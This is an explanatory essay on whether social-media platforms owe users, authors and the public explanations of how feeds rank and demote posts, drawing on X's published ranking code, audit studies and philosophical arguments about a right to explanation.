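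*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a visibility system in the August code, separate from the ranking, that decides whether to show a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it from the feed. The system runs 26 fewer checks if the user follows the author. One of the classifiers for strangers' posts has a low threshold for spam, so it produces more false positives. X can therefore show a post to the author's followers and withhold it from everyone else, which falls between demotion and removal. If X told the author only that the post had not been removed, that would be true, but the author would not learn about the restriction they care about.

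Other rules reduce a post's reach without judging its content. In the August version, a post by someone the user doesn't follow keeps 75 per cent of its score, and so does a reply or repost by someone she does follow. An author's posts after the first also lose points. Her first post in a batch keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on towards a minimum of 25 per cent. These numbers fit the formula

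0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of her posts already counted. An author who posts eight times in a morning may think X is punishing her opinions when she is mostly competing with herself.

A platform can explain these rules exactly because they are simple. For example, "This was your third post in the batch, so it kept 43.75 per cent of its score" fully explains one adjustment without LIME or SHAP. Those methods become relevant for the probabilities and the classifiers' scores, which come from neural networks.

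### What X has published since 2023

Twitter first published ranking code in the spring of 2023. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes the company's summary, in which the system gathers posts from several sources, ranks them with a machine learning model, and then applies filters. Fortune (2023) quotes a critic who called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". (GitHub is a site where programmers share code.)

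CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, noted that key parameters, the trained model and the data were missing from what X published. Outsiders could not easily run the system either, because X did not include the files needed to build the whole of it. Social Media Today says the company then failed to keep the published code up to date, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to do so.

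X published a redesigned system in January 2026 and extended the release twice.

| Release | What it added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The main steps, and a list of weights for predicted reactions | The trained network, the data, and a complete way to build the system |
| January 2026 | The new transformer and the names of 15 predicted reactions | The values of the weights |
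| May 2026 | A small trained network, and code for classifying spam, topics and rule violations | The values of the weights, and the full-size network |
| August 2026 | The weights, the visibility rules, and a tool for authors | Users' data, and details that could help people game the system |

The documentation X published in January gives the same formula as the May version, a sum of weights times probabilities, but not the values of the weights. A reader could learn that replies count in a post's favour, but not whether a reply counts half as much as a like or a hundred times as much. In the worked example, that difference determines whether post A or post B ranks first.

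According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The code multiplies these weights by predictions of what one viewer will do, not by counts of what other people have done. Many people missed this and divided 234 by 0.5 to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the network predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that the viewer will report the post, the post loses 0.234 points, and a 46.8 per cent chance that she will like it adds the same amount. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

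The 2023 release had caused similar confusion. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes one reading in which a like got a boost of 30, a retweet 20 and a reply only 1, so users should aim for likes when they post. CSMaP relayed another in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like only half as much as one retweet. The two sets of numbers can't describe the same step. They probably came from different parts of the pipeline, and publishing them helps only if readers can tell what each number multiplies.

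Weights from different releases are also hard to compare. A later list of the old weights in Social Media Today gives a reply 13.5, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a report −369. Both weights were closer to zero in August 2026. But doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter, and the network now predicts many more reactions than before. The smaller weights alone therefore don't show that X gives less importance to replies or reports.

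### What stays in the network and the data

Even a reader who knew every weight would not know why the network gave post A a 5 per cent chance of a reply, because that number depends on parameters the network learned from users' behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued after the first release that data matters much more than code here. Different algorithms usually behave alike if they learn from the same data, but training the same algorithm on new data can change its behaviour considerably.

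ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X gave outside researchers early access to the August code, and that they trained and ran its scoring system themselves. This shows that the code works, but if the Knight Institute is right, their version could still rank posts quite differently from the one on X's servers unless they had the same data.

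The move to a transformer may have made some biases harder to see. The 2023 code contained tags such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat", which people noticed within hours. Twitter's engineers said the tags only fed internal statistics. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann calls the newer code less transparent than it first appears, because a transformer now controls the selection. If that network favoured one party, no line of code would show it, because the preference would lie in millions of parameters. It might only reflect which posts users had reacted to.

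Someone with the trained network could still test whether an author's name affects its predictions by giving it the same post under two names and comparing the results, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays. That requires access to the network X uses, and the May release included only a small version with two layers.

Readers also have to trust that the published code matches the running system. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check whether the system runs as published. Such a check would help because outsiders can't confirm this by reading even the complete code.

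### What could a platform explain?

A platform can explain its feed at several levels. The examples below refer to posts A and B.

| What the platform explains | Example | What the explanation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | "We rank posts by the reactions we expect from you." | How the company trades one reaction against another, and what the feed favours in practice |
| The weights | "A reply counts as much as ten likes." | Why the network expects a reply |
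| One placement | "Post A came first because you are fairly likely to reply to it." | Posts that never became candidates, and whether the whole feed leans one way |
| One label | "A classifier scored post A as hate speech, which halved its ranking score." | Whether the label is right, and how many readers the author lost |
| Effects over time | "This feed shows you more angry posts than a chronological feed would." | Which step causes this, and why any particular post appeared |

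None of these can replace the others. A company could publish its true objective and weights without knowing that its feed favours angry posts, because that effect depends on how people react to anger. It could also explain every post's placement correctly without anyone noticing the pattern.

Van Drunen, Helberger and Bastian (2019), in *Know your algorithm*, think the most useful explanations of news algorithms describe the overall effect on a reader's news diet and the editorial values built into the algorithm. They base this on the right to receive information, which people exercise by weighing different accounts of the world. Telling a reader only that an algorithm selects "relevant" news explains little, because relevance can mean many things. Knowing that it shows her mostly local stories, or that the editors promote investigative reporting, would help her decide what to look for elsewhere.

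They are more sceptical about explaining single decisions and about counterfactual explanations, which they say face practical and normative barriers. For example, "Post B would have come first if your chance of replying to post A had been below 4 per cent" is correct, but the user can hardly act on it. Each placement also depends on all the other candidates, so the same score of 0.90 might put post B second today and fortieth tomorrow.

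Still, explaining one post's placement can correct a mistaken inference. Brown argues that recommendations affect how people understand themselves, and that opaque ones may lead them to false conclusions. For example, a teenager whose feed fills with videos about a mental disorder may think the system has detected it in her. Even a modest explanation, such as "You watched two similar videos to the end", would show her that the system has made no diagnosis.

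### Are notices to viewers accurate?

Many platforms offer a notice with a title such as "Why am I seeing this?" In a study published in 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues placed their own advertisements on Facebook and compared the reasons Facebook gave users with the targeting they had chosen. The notices were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Each named at most one of the characteristics the researchers had used, usually the most common one. If an advertiser targeted people by a sensitive interest and a very common trait, the notice might mention only the trait.

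Advertisements are easier to explain than ordinary posts because an advertiser chooses its audience by a list of criteria, which the platform could show to users. Ordinary posts have no such list. Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues reported in 2024 that TikTok's stated reasons for recommending videos were generic and sometimes didn't match what their test accounts had done.

Notices may also be hard to find. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) recorded 210 cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. A cue was a label, menu, setting or help page with information for users about ranking, advertising or moderation. They noted whether each cue appeared beside the content, whether it offered anything checkable, such as a history or a public archive, and whether it let users challenge a decision.

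| Subject of the cue | Number | Beside the content | Something to check | A way to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Cues about ranking were the most numerous but rarely appeared where users would notice them. A cue in a post's menu typically took two taps to reach, one in the settings took four, and a help page took five. Guo and Wei did not test whether the cues were accurate, and errors in an explanation that nobody can check could go unnoticed for years. They also caution that apps differ between regions and accounts, so the percentages are a snapshot.

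### Do viewers understand and use them?

Many users don't know at first that software selects what they see. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half didn't know that an algorithm filtered their feed. Some had concluded that friends whose posts never appeared had stopped sharing with them. In a 2018 survey cited by van Drunen and colleagues, only 29 per cent of respondents knew that an algorithm makes most decisions about which stories appear in a newsfeed. Awareness has probably grown since then.

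Explanations can correct such basic misconceptions. In a 2018 online experiment, Emilee Rader and colleagues showed people different explanations of Facebook's feed. Every kind made them more aware of how the system works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control it. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or sensible, which makes sense because people can know how a system predicts likes without knowing what they ought to see.

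In *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) asked 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day when they would want explanations. They mostly wanted one when something unfamiliar appeared, and they wanted to know how Facebook was using their personal data. They asked for short, non-technical explanations and some control over the recommendations. They also expected explanations to improve their experience, but this is weak evidence that explanations would do so, because most participants had never seen one and had to imagine it.

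Users reasonably want control, but platforms often leave the effects of their controls unclear. In Guo and Wei's collection, 29 per cent of cues let users act on a piece of content, such as by hiding it, and 11 per cent let them change their preferences. Only 9 per cent of all cues stated how far or how long a choice would apply. A user who taps "see less" may not know whether she is rejecting one post, its author or the whole topic.

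Some of these controls do very little. A 2022 Mozilla study tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. The button sent YouTube a different signal for each group and no signal for the control group. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent of similar unwanted recommendations, but "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent. A notice that offered "Not interested" as the remedy would be easy to understand but would mislead most users about what it does.

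### What authors learn about their posts

The best-known evidence on explaining decisions to authors comes from Reddit, where each community's volunteer moderators remove posts with the help of automated tools. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and compared what users did after removals with and without an explanation. Users who got explanations had lower odds of another removal. Explanations written by human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

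The study was observational. Moderators decided which removals to explain, and communities that explain removals may differ from others in other ways. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences but can't have adjusted for all. Even so, the finding about bots is encouraging for platforms too large for moderators to write to every author.

Users could often learn about the community's norms from those explanations, such as which kinds of post belong there. The explanations justified the decision and didn't describe how a classifier had computed a score. An author who is told about a rule against insults can follow it in her next post. If she were instead shown a list of the words that raised her score, such as "parasites" in a comment condemning the insult, she might only learn to avoid the word.

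In a companion study the same year, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18 per cent thought the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent did not understand why it had happened. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

These results concern removal, which authors usually discover sooner or later. If a platform demotes a post instead, its author may never know there is anything to ask about. Users call it shadowbanning when a platform limits someone's reach without telling them. X has long denied doing this, according to ETV Bharat.

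In August 2026, X began testing a page called "Under the Hood" for authors who suspect the platform is limiting their reach. The company told Social Media Today that people should be able to find this out for themselves. ETV Bharat reports that the test is open to accounts at least a year old with at least ten posts in the past month. Their owners can download a file showing whether X has flagged or labelled their account or posts during that month. The file is in a technical format that many people would need help to read.

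*X is testing a tool …* (Bell, 2026) reports that the tool gives aggregate information, not an account of each post. The person who wrote post A might therefore learn that a label had affected some of her posts, and suspect a problem. But she would not learn that a classifier had halved post A's score, so she would not know enough to dispute it.

X extended the page in September. Washenko (2026) reports in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that authors can now see when a country's law has reduced a post's reach. The August code already included a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts from followed accounts differently. Telling authors that a law reduced their reach is unusually useful because it shows them who made the rule, so they can take their complaint to the legislature or the courts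 instead of the platform.

If a platform tells authors exactly what raises a post's score, they can write to suit the score instead of their readers, and spammers have the strongest motive to do so. According to Bell, X gives this as its reason for holding back some details. The risk depends on the kind of explanation. A spammer gains little from learning that X forbids spam, but a lot from learning which features a spam classifier looks for.

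### Measuring the feed from outside

Researchers can measure what a feed favours without any explanation from the platform. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the company first published its code. A browser extension collected about ten tweets from the top of each user's personalised feed and about ten from a chronological feed of the accounts that user followed. The researchers then asked the users about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

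| Share of political tweets that | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| were hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Users slightly preferred the personalised feed's tweets overall, but not its political tweets. The feed ranked tweets by users' predicted reactions, which in politics differed from what users said they wanted. When the researchers reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the user's own side.

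The audit measured the combined effect of every step by comparing two whole feeds, so it can't show whether the anger came from the choice of candidates, the predictions or the weights. The published weights suggest that the high reply weight may contribute, because if angry posts attract replies, it will lift them as it lifted post A. X could test this by lowering the weight for a random group of users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't change the weight.

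The audit also didn't follow users over time, but a large experiment around the 2020 US election did. With the cooperation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users of both platforms to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation or knowledge, but three months may be too short for either to change. Most other people's feeds also stayed as they were, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

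## Do the reasons for explaining a diagnosis apply to ranking?

The case for explaining a diagnosis is strong because five conditions hold at once. A single wrong result can lead to a patient's death. Each result is about one identifiable patient. The result can be factually wrong, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. The doctor can use an explanation before treatment starts. And with so much at stake, a hospital can justify the work of explaining a few dozen results a day.

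Five cases show how far the same conditions hold for ranking:

- A video platform recommends a film about repairing old radios to a man who repairs old radios.
- A nurse posts that a manufacturer has recalled a batch of children's medicine, which is true. A classifier labels the post as health misinformation, and the platform demotes it.
- A teenager watches a weight-loss video to the end. Within weeks, such videos fill her feed.
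- A platform ranks news about an election for millions of voters.
- A hospital has more patients than operating slots, so it orders its waiting list by each patient's predicted risk of dying.

The hospital's software ranks patients much as a feed's software ranks posts.

### How much harm can one ranking do?

According to Robbins, whether a decision needs an explanation depends on what is being decided and the harm it could do, not on the process behind it. He objects to requiring explanations from all AI because that would deprive people of many low-risk uses. His test gives sensible answers in easy cases. A bad film recommendation might waste ten minutes of someone's time, so nobody needs to explain it. But if a hospital ranks a patient tenth instead of second, the patient may die waiting, so a ranking can need an explanation as much as a diagnosis does.

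Since 2002, the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver transplant by a score that predicts their risk of dying within three months. The formula is public, and researchers found that it underestimated women's risk, partly because the result of one blood test it uses depends on muscle mass. A revised score took effect in 2023.

Classifying posts can also have grave consequences. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and officials revoke the visas of students it flags. Officials reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students did not get to see the evidence. If a platform put a similar label on the same post, the student might lose only some readers.

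Robbins's test is harder to apply to the nurse's case. She loses little if few people see her post, but a parent who misses its warning may give a child the recalled medicine. The test is also hard to apply to the teenager's feed, because no single video seriously harms her.

Robbins adds that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But those people could write ordinary software based on those considerations, and wouldn't need machine learning.

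This goes too far, because it is easier to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones. The researchers who studied COVID-19 networks knew that a marker in the corner of an X-ray was irrelevant, though they could not have written rules for reading X-rays. A moderator who learns that the classifier reacted to the word "recalled" can see that the word is not evidence of a falsehood. Bad reasons are harder to recognise in the ranking of election news, because people disagree about which considerations should put one story above another.

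### Who is the decision about?

A diagnosis is about one patient, while a ranking affects the people who read the list and the people whose items are on it. On the hospital's list, moving one patient up moves another down. The hospital therefore can't fully explain one patient's place without mentioning the others, though it could tell her, without naming anyone, that three people have a higher predicted risk.

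In the nurse's case, the parents who needed the warning have the most to lose, but they don't know that anyone made a decision. The platform can't explain the demotion to them because it doesn't know who they are, but it can explain it to the nurse. If she then gets the label removed, the explanation will have protected her readers more than it protected her.

Election news affects the whole electorate, including people who never use the platform, because they live under the government its users help to elect.

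### Can a ranking be wrong?

The hospital's ranking combines facts with a choice that is not factual. Suppose it has one operating slot and two patients.

| | Risk of dying without the operation | Risk with the operation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Patient B | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Ranking by risk puts patient A first, while ranking by benefit puts patient B first. The hospital can check the risk estimates against what happens to its patients, and it should, because a model that had learned the asthma pattern would rank asthma patients dangerously low. But no data can show whether the hospital ought to rank by risk or by benefit, and an explanation of how a network arrived at 30 per cent would not cover that choice.

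A feed also relies on predictions that can be wrong, such as a 5 per cent chance of a reply, but accurate predictions don't make the ranking good. Brown points out that someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The teenager may watch because the videos make her anxious about her body. The software correctly predicts that she will watch the next one, and no single recommendation contains a factual error.

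A user can draw a false conclusion from her feed. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman in London whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she behaves like a conservative, so she limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the platform recommended the posts mainly because of her neighbourhood. An explanation would have corrected a factual mistake, though one made by Farah rather than the software.

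The nurse's case is the closest to a diagnosis here, because the manufacturer either recalled the medicine or it didn't.

### Can anyone act in time?

A doctor can postpone treatment while she checks a doubtful result, and patients may wait weeks to be treated, but posts lose their audience much faster. If the nurse wins her appeal after four days, most of her potential readers will have moved on to newer posts, and some children may already have taken the medicine.

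The teenager has time to act on an explanation of why she sees the videos, but if they have made her preoccupied with her weight, it may not make her want to stop watching. Her parents could act, and the company could change what it recommends to people her age. For election news, researchers and regulators can do more than individual voters, but only if they get the information before the vote.

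### What would explanations cost?

Some explanations of rankings are easy to produce. For example, the platform can automatically show the man who repairs radios the message "You watched similar videos." Calculating how much each word or image region contributed to the score would take far more computation.

People have to review appeals. If a platform demoted a million posts a day, 2 per cent of the authors appealed, and each appeal took five minutes to review, the platform would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days. A large company could afford that, but no company could have people explain the position of every post in every feed.

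Explanations are also more likely to help people cheat on a platform than in a hospital, because a spammer who learns why a post ranked low can rewrite it in seconds, while a patient can't easily fake a blood test. A doctor could still exaggerate a patient's symptoms to move her up a waiting list.

| | Grave harm from one decision? | Whom is it about? | A fact to get wrong? | Can someone act in time? | Tolerable cost? |
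|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia diagnosis | Yes | The patient | Yes | Yes, her doctor | Yes |
| Hobby video | No | The viewer and the film-maker | Hardly | Yes, but with little to gain | Yes, for one short line |
| Demoted health post | Rarely for the author, possibly for readers | The author, and readers who never learn of it | Yes | Only within hours | Yes, for a notice and an appeal |
| Teenager's feed | No, but possibly from many | The teenager | Not in any one recommendation | Her parents and the company, more than she can | Yes, for a summary of her feed |
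| Election news | No, but possibly from many | The whole electorate | Not in the order itself | Researchers and regulators, before the vote | Yes for tests, no for every placement |
| Hospital waiting list | Yes | Every patient on it | Yes in the risks, no in the choice to rank by risk | Yes, doctors and patients | Yes |

### A thousand harms a day

Suppose that each ranking has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, such as an eating disorder, and that a platform computes a billion rankings a day. On an average day, the rankings would then cause

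1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

serious harms. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rate.

If the platform explained each of those thousand rankings, every explanation might be accurate and sound harmless. One might be "You watched a similar video to the end", which could also be true of millions of rankings that hurt nobody. So people could read all thousand explanations and not notice that anything was wrong.

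The tiny risk per ranking can also add up to a larger risk per person. If the billion rankings go to 100 million users, each user gets 3,650 a year and has a yearly risk of about 0.36 per cent. If the whole risk falls on the one user in ten who is vulnerable to such videos, each vulnerable user's yearly risk is about 3.6 per cent. A doctor would discuss a risk that high with a patient before starting a treatment. Whether ranking counts as low-stakes therefore depends on whether people judge a single ranking, a year of one person's rankings, or all the platform's rankings in a day.

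To find such a pattern, someone has to compare groups of users. Suppose the platform shows fewer weight-loss videos to a tenth of its users, which halves their risk, and leaves the feeds of another tenth unchanged. Suppose also that 200 people in each group develop an eating disorder each day for reasons unrelated to the videos.

| | Expected cases in one day | Expected cases in a week |
|---|---|---|
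| Unchanged feed | 300 | 2,100 |
| Fewer weight-loss videos | 250 | 1,750 |
| Difference | 50 | 350 |
| Typical difference due to chance | 23 | 62 |

The difference could still be a coincidence after one day, but it almost certainly isn't after a week. In practice the test would be much harder, because eating disorders develop over months and the platform doesn't have access to medical records.

In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google showed advertisements suggesting that a person had an arrest record more often in searches for names associated with Black people than for names associated with White people, whether or not the person had a record. Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss her study in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. Sweeney couldn't see how Google's software chose the advertisements, but it could have learned the pattern from people's clicks. If Google had explained one advertisement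 by saying that people who made similar searches had clicked on it, the explanation wouldn't have revealed that race made a difference.

Medicine has hidden patterns too, and researchers usually found those in X-ray classifiers by comparing groups. But a misdiagnosed patient has suffered enough to complain, and a hospital that investigates her case may find others like it. A viewer who sees a few more unpleasant videos than she would like is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

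### Knowledge that people need to run their lives

In 2022, the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen argued that the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether a machine made the decision. If an overworked doctor phones a patient, tells her she needs heart surgery and gives no reasons, the patient has as much reason to complain as if a computer had done the same.

Jongepier and Keymolen argue that people have a right to an explanation if they would otherwise lose some of their *core deliberative agency*, and if some other person or institution has the missing knowledge or is responsible for providing it. Core deliberative agency is the ability to make important judgements and plans for one's own reasons. A driver who doesn't know that a roundabout is closed may arrive late for a meeting, but this doesn't affect her core agency. Jongepier and Keymolen compare withholding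 an important explanation to lying, because both can leave people unable to choose for themselves what to do.

This test handles the teenager's feed better than Robbins's does. The result depends on how much the missing knowledge matters to her, so the test can take months of videos into account even if no single recommendation was serious. What she knows about her feed may affect how she sees her body and whether she starts a diet. The results for the hobby video, which fails, and the waiting list, which passes, don't change.

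Jongepier and Keymolen also hold that people mainly need reasons rather than causes. "The network predicted that you would watch it" gives the teenager a cause. The company's reason might be that it rewards viewing time regardless of the subject, and only people at the company can defend that choice.

The test is vaguer for election news. On the more plausible reading, a voter needs to know how her feed selects news, but not why one story came fourth. On a broader reading, almost any fact about the feed might seem important enough, because political beliefs are central to many people's identity.

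Rubel and colleagues give more precise conditions. One of their cases is that of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job offer at the Red Cross because a background-check company had confused her with a woman in Illinois who had the same name and had faced a drug charge. At least ten other companies also held false information about Taylor, and some refused to correct it.

They argue that a person has a claim to information about a decision system if

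- the information helps her act according to her values,
- it does so because the system has restricted her ability to act,
- the system's effects bear heavily on important parts of her life, and
- the information lets her correct or reduce those effects.

Other claims can outweigh this one. It is stronger if the system purports to judge people by things they are responsible for and also makes errors.

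Rubel and colleagues say that music recommendations, suggested driving routes and election advertisements don't restrict people's ability to act. They don't discuss the author of a demoted post, but their conditions are fairly easy to apply to the nurse. The information would help her, and she could use it to correct the label. The label is also based on her own words, and it is wrong. The doubtful condition is that the demotion must significantly affect her life. It probably doesn't if she posts once a month, but it might if she runs a health charity that reaches patients mainly through the platform.

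Whether the platform has restricted her depends on what one compares the demotion with. Rubel and colleagues think the right comparison is a world without the algorithmic system. On that view, the platform restricts the nurse if it hides her post from followers who would have seen it in a chronological feed, but not if it only fails to recommend the post to strangers, whom she would not have reached anyway. This view seems too generous to a platform that recommends most posts to strangers but excludes hers because of a false label.

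Rubel and colleagues also hold that when the stakes are high, people are entitled to know enough to understand what is happening to them, even if they can't change anything. The teenager's claim is of this kind. She might need only a short account of what her feed responds to and where it goes wrong, which is easier to provide than the information needed to challenge a decision.

### Consent and trust

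In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base the right on trust rather than grave harm. A user agrees to a company's use of her data when she signs up, but neither she nor the company can foresee everything its software will later infer from the data. Her consent is therefore incomplete unless she has some assurance that she can trust the company. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards provides this assurance as nothing else does.

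According to one story, a father complained to the retailer Target because it had sent his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes. She turned out to be pregnant, and Target's software had inferred this from her activity on its website. The problem is that she had never knowingly agreed to let a shop work out that she was pregnant. A test based on errors or harsh decisions would miss this, because the prediction was correct and Target had denied her nothing.

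Kim and Routledge distinguish two kinds of explanation that a company may owe after the fact. A remedial explanation, which the nurse needs, helps someone the company has harmed or wronged seek redress. An updating explanation helps users decide whether to opt out, and would suit a viewer whose feed has started to use information in new ways. Because the argument doesn't depend on grave harm, even the man who repairs radios could have a modest claim to an explanation.

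The argument is weak where it claims that explanations provide a unique kind of assurance. Passengers trust airlines because of inspections and safety records, without hearing why a pilot changed course. Users might similarly trust a platform because independent auditors have access to its systems. Van Drunen and colleagues add that people should trust a company only as much as it deserves. An inaccurate explanation could do more harm than no explanation if it made users trust a company that misused their data.

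The argument also depends on an agreement between the company and its users, so it can't easily account for what a platform owes to people who never signed up but live with the result of an election.

### Power over attention

In work published in 2024, Seth Lazar argues that people who use algorithms to exercise power over others must be able to show that they do so legitimately and with proper authority. They owe that explanation to the political community, not only to the people a particular decision affects. Because attention is limited, a company that controls what millions of people see first has considerable power. On Lazar's view, the company would owe the public an account of how it ranks election news even if nobody could point to a voter who was harmed.

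Rubel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Citizens make a government legitimate partly by judging how public life works, and they need information to do so. So White people, who have little personal stake in the arrest advertisements, also have a claim to know about them. Google isn't a government, but Rubel and colleagues argue that its role in modern life is large enough for the claim to apply.

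The case for explaining a personalised ranking is stronger than the case for explaining a newspaper's front page. Newspaper editors also have power over attention, and they aren't expected to explain their choices to every reader. But everyone can see the same front page, and a newspaper builds up a reputation that readers can rely on. According to van Drunen and colleagues, personalisation removes this protection. Each reader gets a different selection, so readers can't tell much from their own about what others will see. They may also assume that editors chose the stories when the marketing department or an outside company helped to design the ranking.

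Concern for press freedom limits what Van Drunen and colleagues ask for. They want readers, other journalists and the market to put pressure on news organisations, without officials deciding which stories should come first. An organisation that has to explain its editorial values remains free to choose them. They think such explanations could benefit publishers who use personalisation to serve traditional news values, because readers could distinguish them from companies that only want to increase viewing time.

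Pamuk worries that the wrong kind of explanation can increase the explainer's power. She discusses counterfactual explanations from governments. Suppose a government uses software to tell the parents of a child at risk that they could keep the child if they moved house. The parents now know how to keep their child, but they have little choice except to obey a system whose reasoning they can't question.

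The same thing could happen on a platform, though with less at stake. A platform might tell the nurse that her post would have kept its reach without the word "recalled". She could then win back her readers by removing the word that makes the post a warning. Van Drunen and colleagues see a similar danger for readers. If a platform tells a reader that she would see less news about a war if she stopped opening stories about it, she may avoid a story she wants to read for fear of getting many more.

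Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system instead. They should explain in plain terms what the system is for, how it distributes benefits and burdens, and why that distribution meets standards that people have set politically. Extending this requirement to platforms needs further argument, because citizens don't elect the people who run them. Lazar's argument supports the extension if a platform has enough power over public debate.

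### The case for extending the duty

The best argument for requiring platforms to explain their rankings is that users lack a protection that patients have. A patient who doesn't understand a diagnosis can still rely on her doctor, who has a professional duty to act in her interest. A platform earns money from a teenager's attention, and no one with a similar duty to her reviews the ranking before she sees it. So the same amount of risk may call for more explanation from a platform than from a hospital.

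According to a leaked Facebook document that Brown mentions, the company could detect when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Critics feared that Facebook would use this to target them with advertisements. Facebook said at the time that it did not offer advertisers tools to target people by emotional state. The document doesn't prove that anyone exploited these feelings, but users could not have found out for themselves whether anyone did.

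A critic could reply that users, unlike many patients, can protect themselves by closing the app. This is a reasonable answer for the man who repairs radios, but a weaker one for the teenager if all her friends use the platform. Being able to close the app also does not protect the children whose parents missed the nurse's warning.

The case for explanation is stronger for ranking because of its scale. A doctor's bad habit may harm dozens of patients, while one badly chosen ranking weight can affect every user on the same day. Justifying that weight to the public also takes about the same effort for ten thousand users as for a billion, so the effort per user is trivial on a large platform.

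### The case against

The most serious objection is that explanations are the wrong remedy. Even in medicine, explanations have rarely helped doctors catch a model's mistakes, and trials have provided better evidence of safety. If the harm from ranking appears only in statistics, people who want to prevent it should run tests and limit what platforms may do. Explaining a billion rankings would produce so much text that it could distract people from the statistical pattern.

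This objection is largely right about explanations of individual recommendations. But people who test a feed can better decide what to measure if they know what the company is trying to achieve. If a test shows that a feed increases both viewing time and anger, someone has to judge whether the trade-off is acceptable, and the public can't dispute the company's judgement without knowing its reasons. The objection also doesn't apply to the nurse, who could correct a specific error if the platform told her about it.

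Another objection is that nobody has a right to an audience, so a platform may rank a post fortieth without explanation, just as a newspaper may reject a reader's letter without saying why. That seems correct for ordinary ranking, in which a post loses to others that users are more likely to enjoy. But when a platform demotes a post because of a label, it makes a claim about the post that can be false. Secrecy makes this worse, because a writer whose letter isn't printed knows it and can send the letter elsewhere, while the nurse may think that her followers have read the warning.

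A practical objection is that few people would read the explanations. Rubel and colleagues reply that few patients refuse a treatment after hearing about its risks, but doctors still owe them the information. The comparison is limited because a patient may face such a choice once a year, while a user sees hundreds of posts a day. Platforms can reduce the problem by explaining ordinary recommendations only when someone asks.

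### What viewers, authors and the public are owed

A viewer who asks which of her actions or characteristics affect her feed most has a reasonable claim to an answer. Brown notes that "Users like you watched this" is worthless unless the platform explains what "like you" means. If the platform had told Farah that the phrase meant people in her neighbourhood, she would not have drawn a conclusion about her character.

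The teenager needs something broader. Van Drunen and colleagues suggest showing readers what their feed leaves out, letting them see a version without personalisation, or comparing their news with what they saw before or with what a similar reader sees. A platform could adapt the last idea and tell her, "Weight-loss videos made up 40 per cent of your feed this month, compared with 3 per cent for most people your age". This would reveal a pattern that no explanation of a single video could, and she or her parents could act on it. She may never think to ask for this comparison, so the platform should show it to her automatically.

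A platform owes an author whose post simply ranked low only the general rules. An author whose post it demoted because of a label has a stronger claim to an explanation, which grows with the size of the demotion and the importance of the post. The platform should tell her promptly that it has reduced the post's reach, which rule it applied and which statement it considers false. Rubel and colleagues also argue that people have a claim to correct false information in systems that seriously affect their lives. The nurse could then submit the manufacturer's recall notice, and a reviewer could restore the post within hours. She doesn't need to know how much each word added to the classifier's score.

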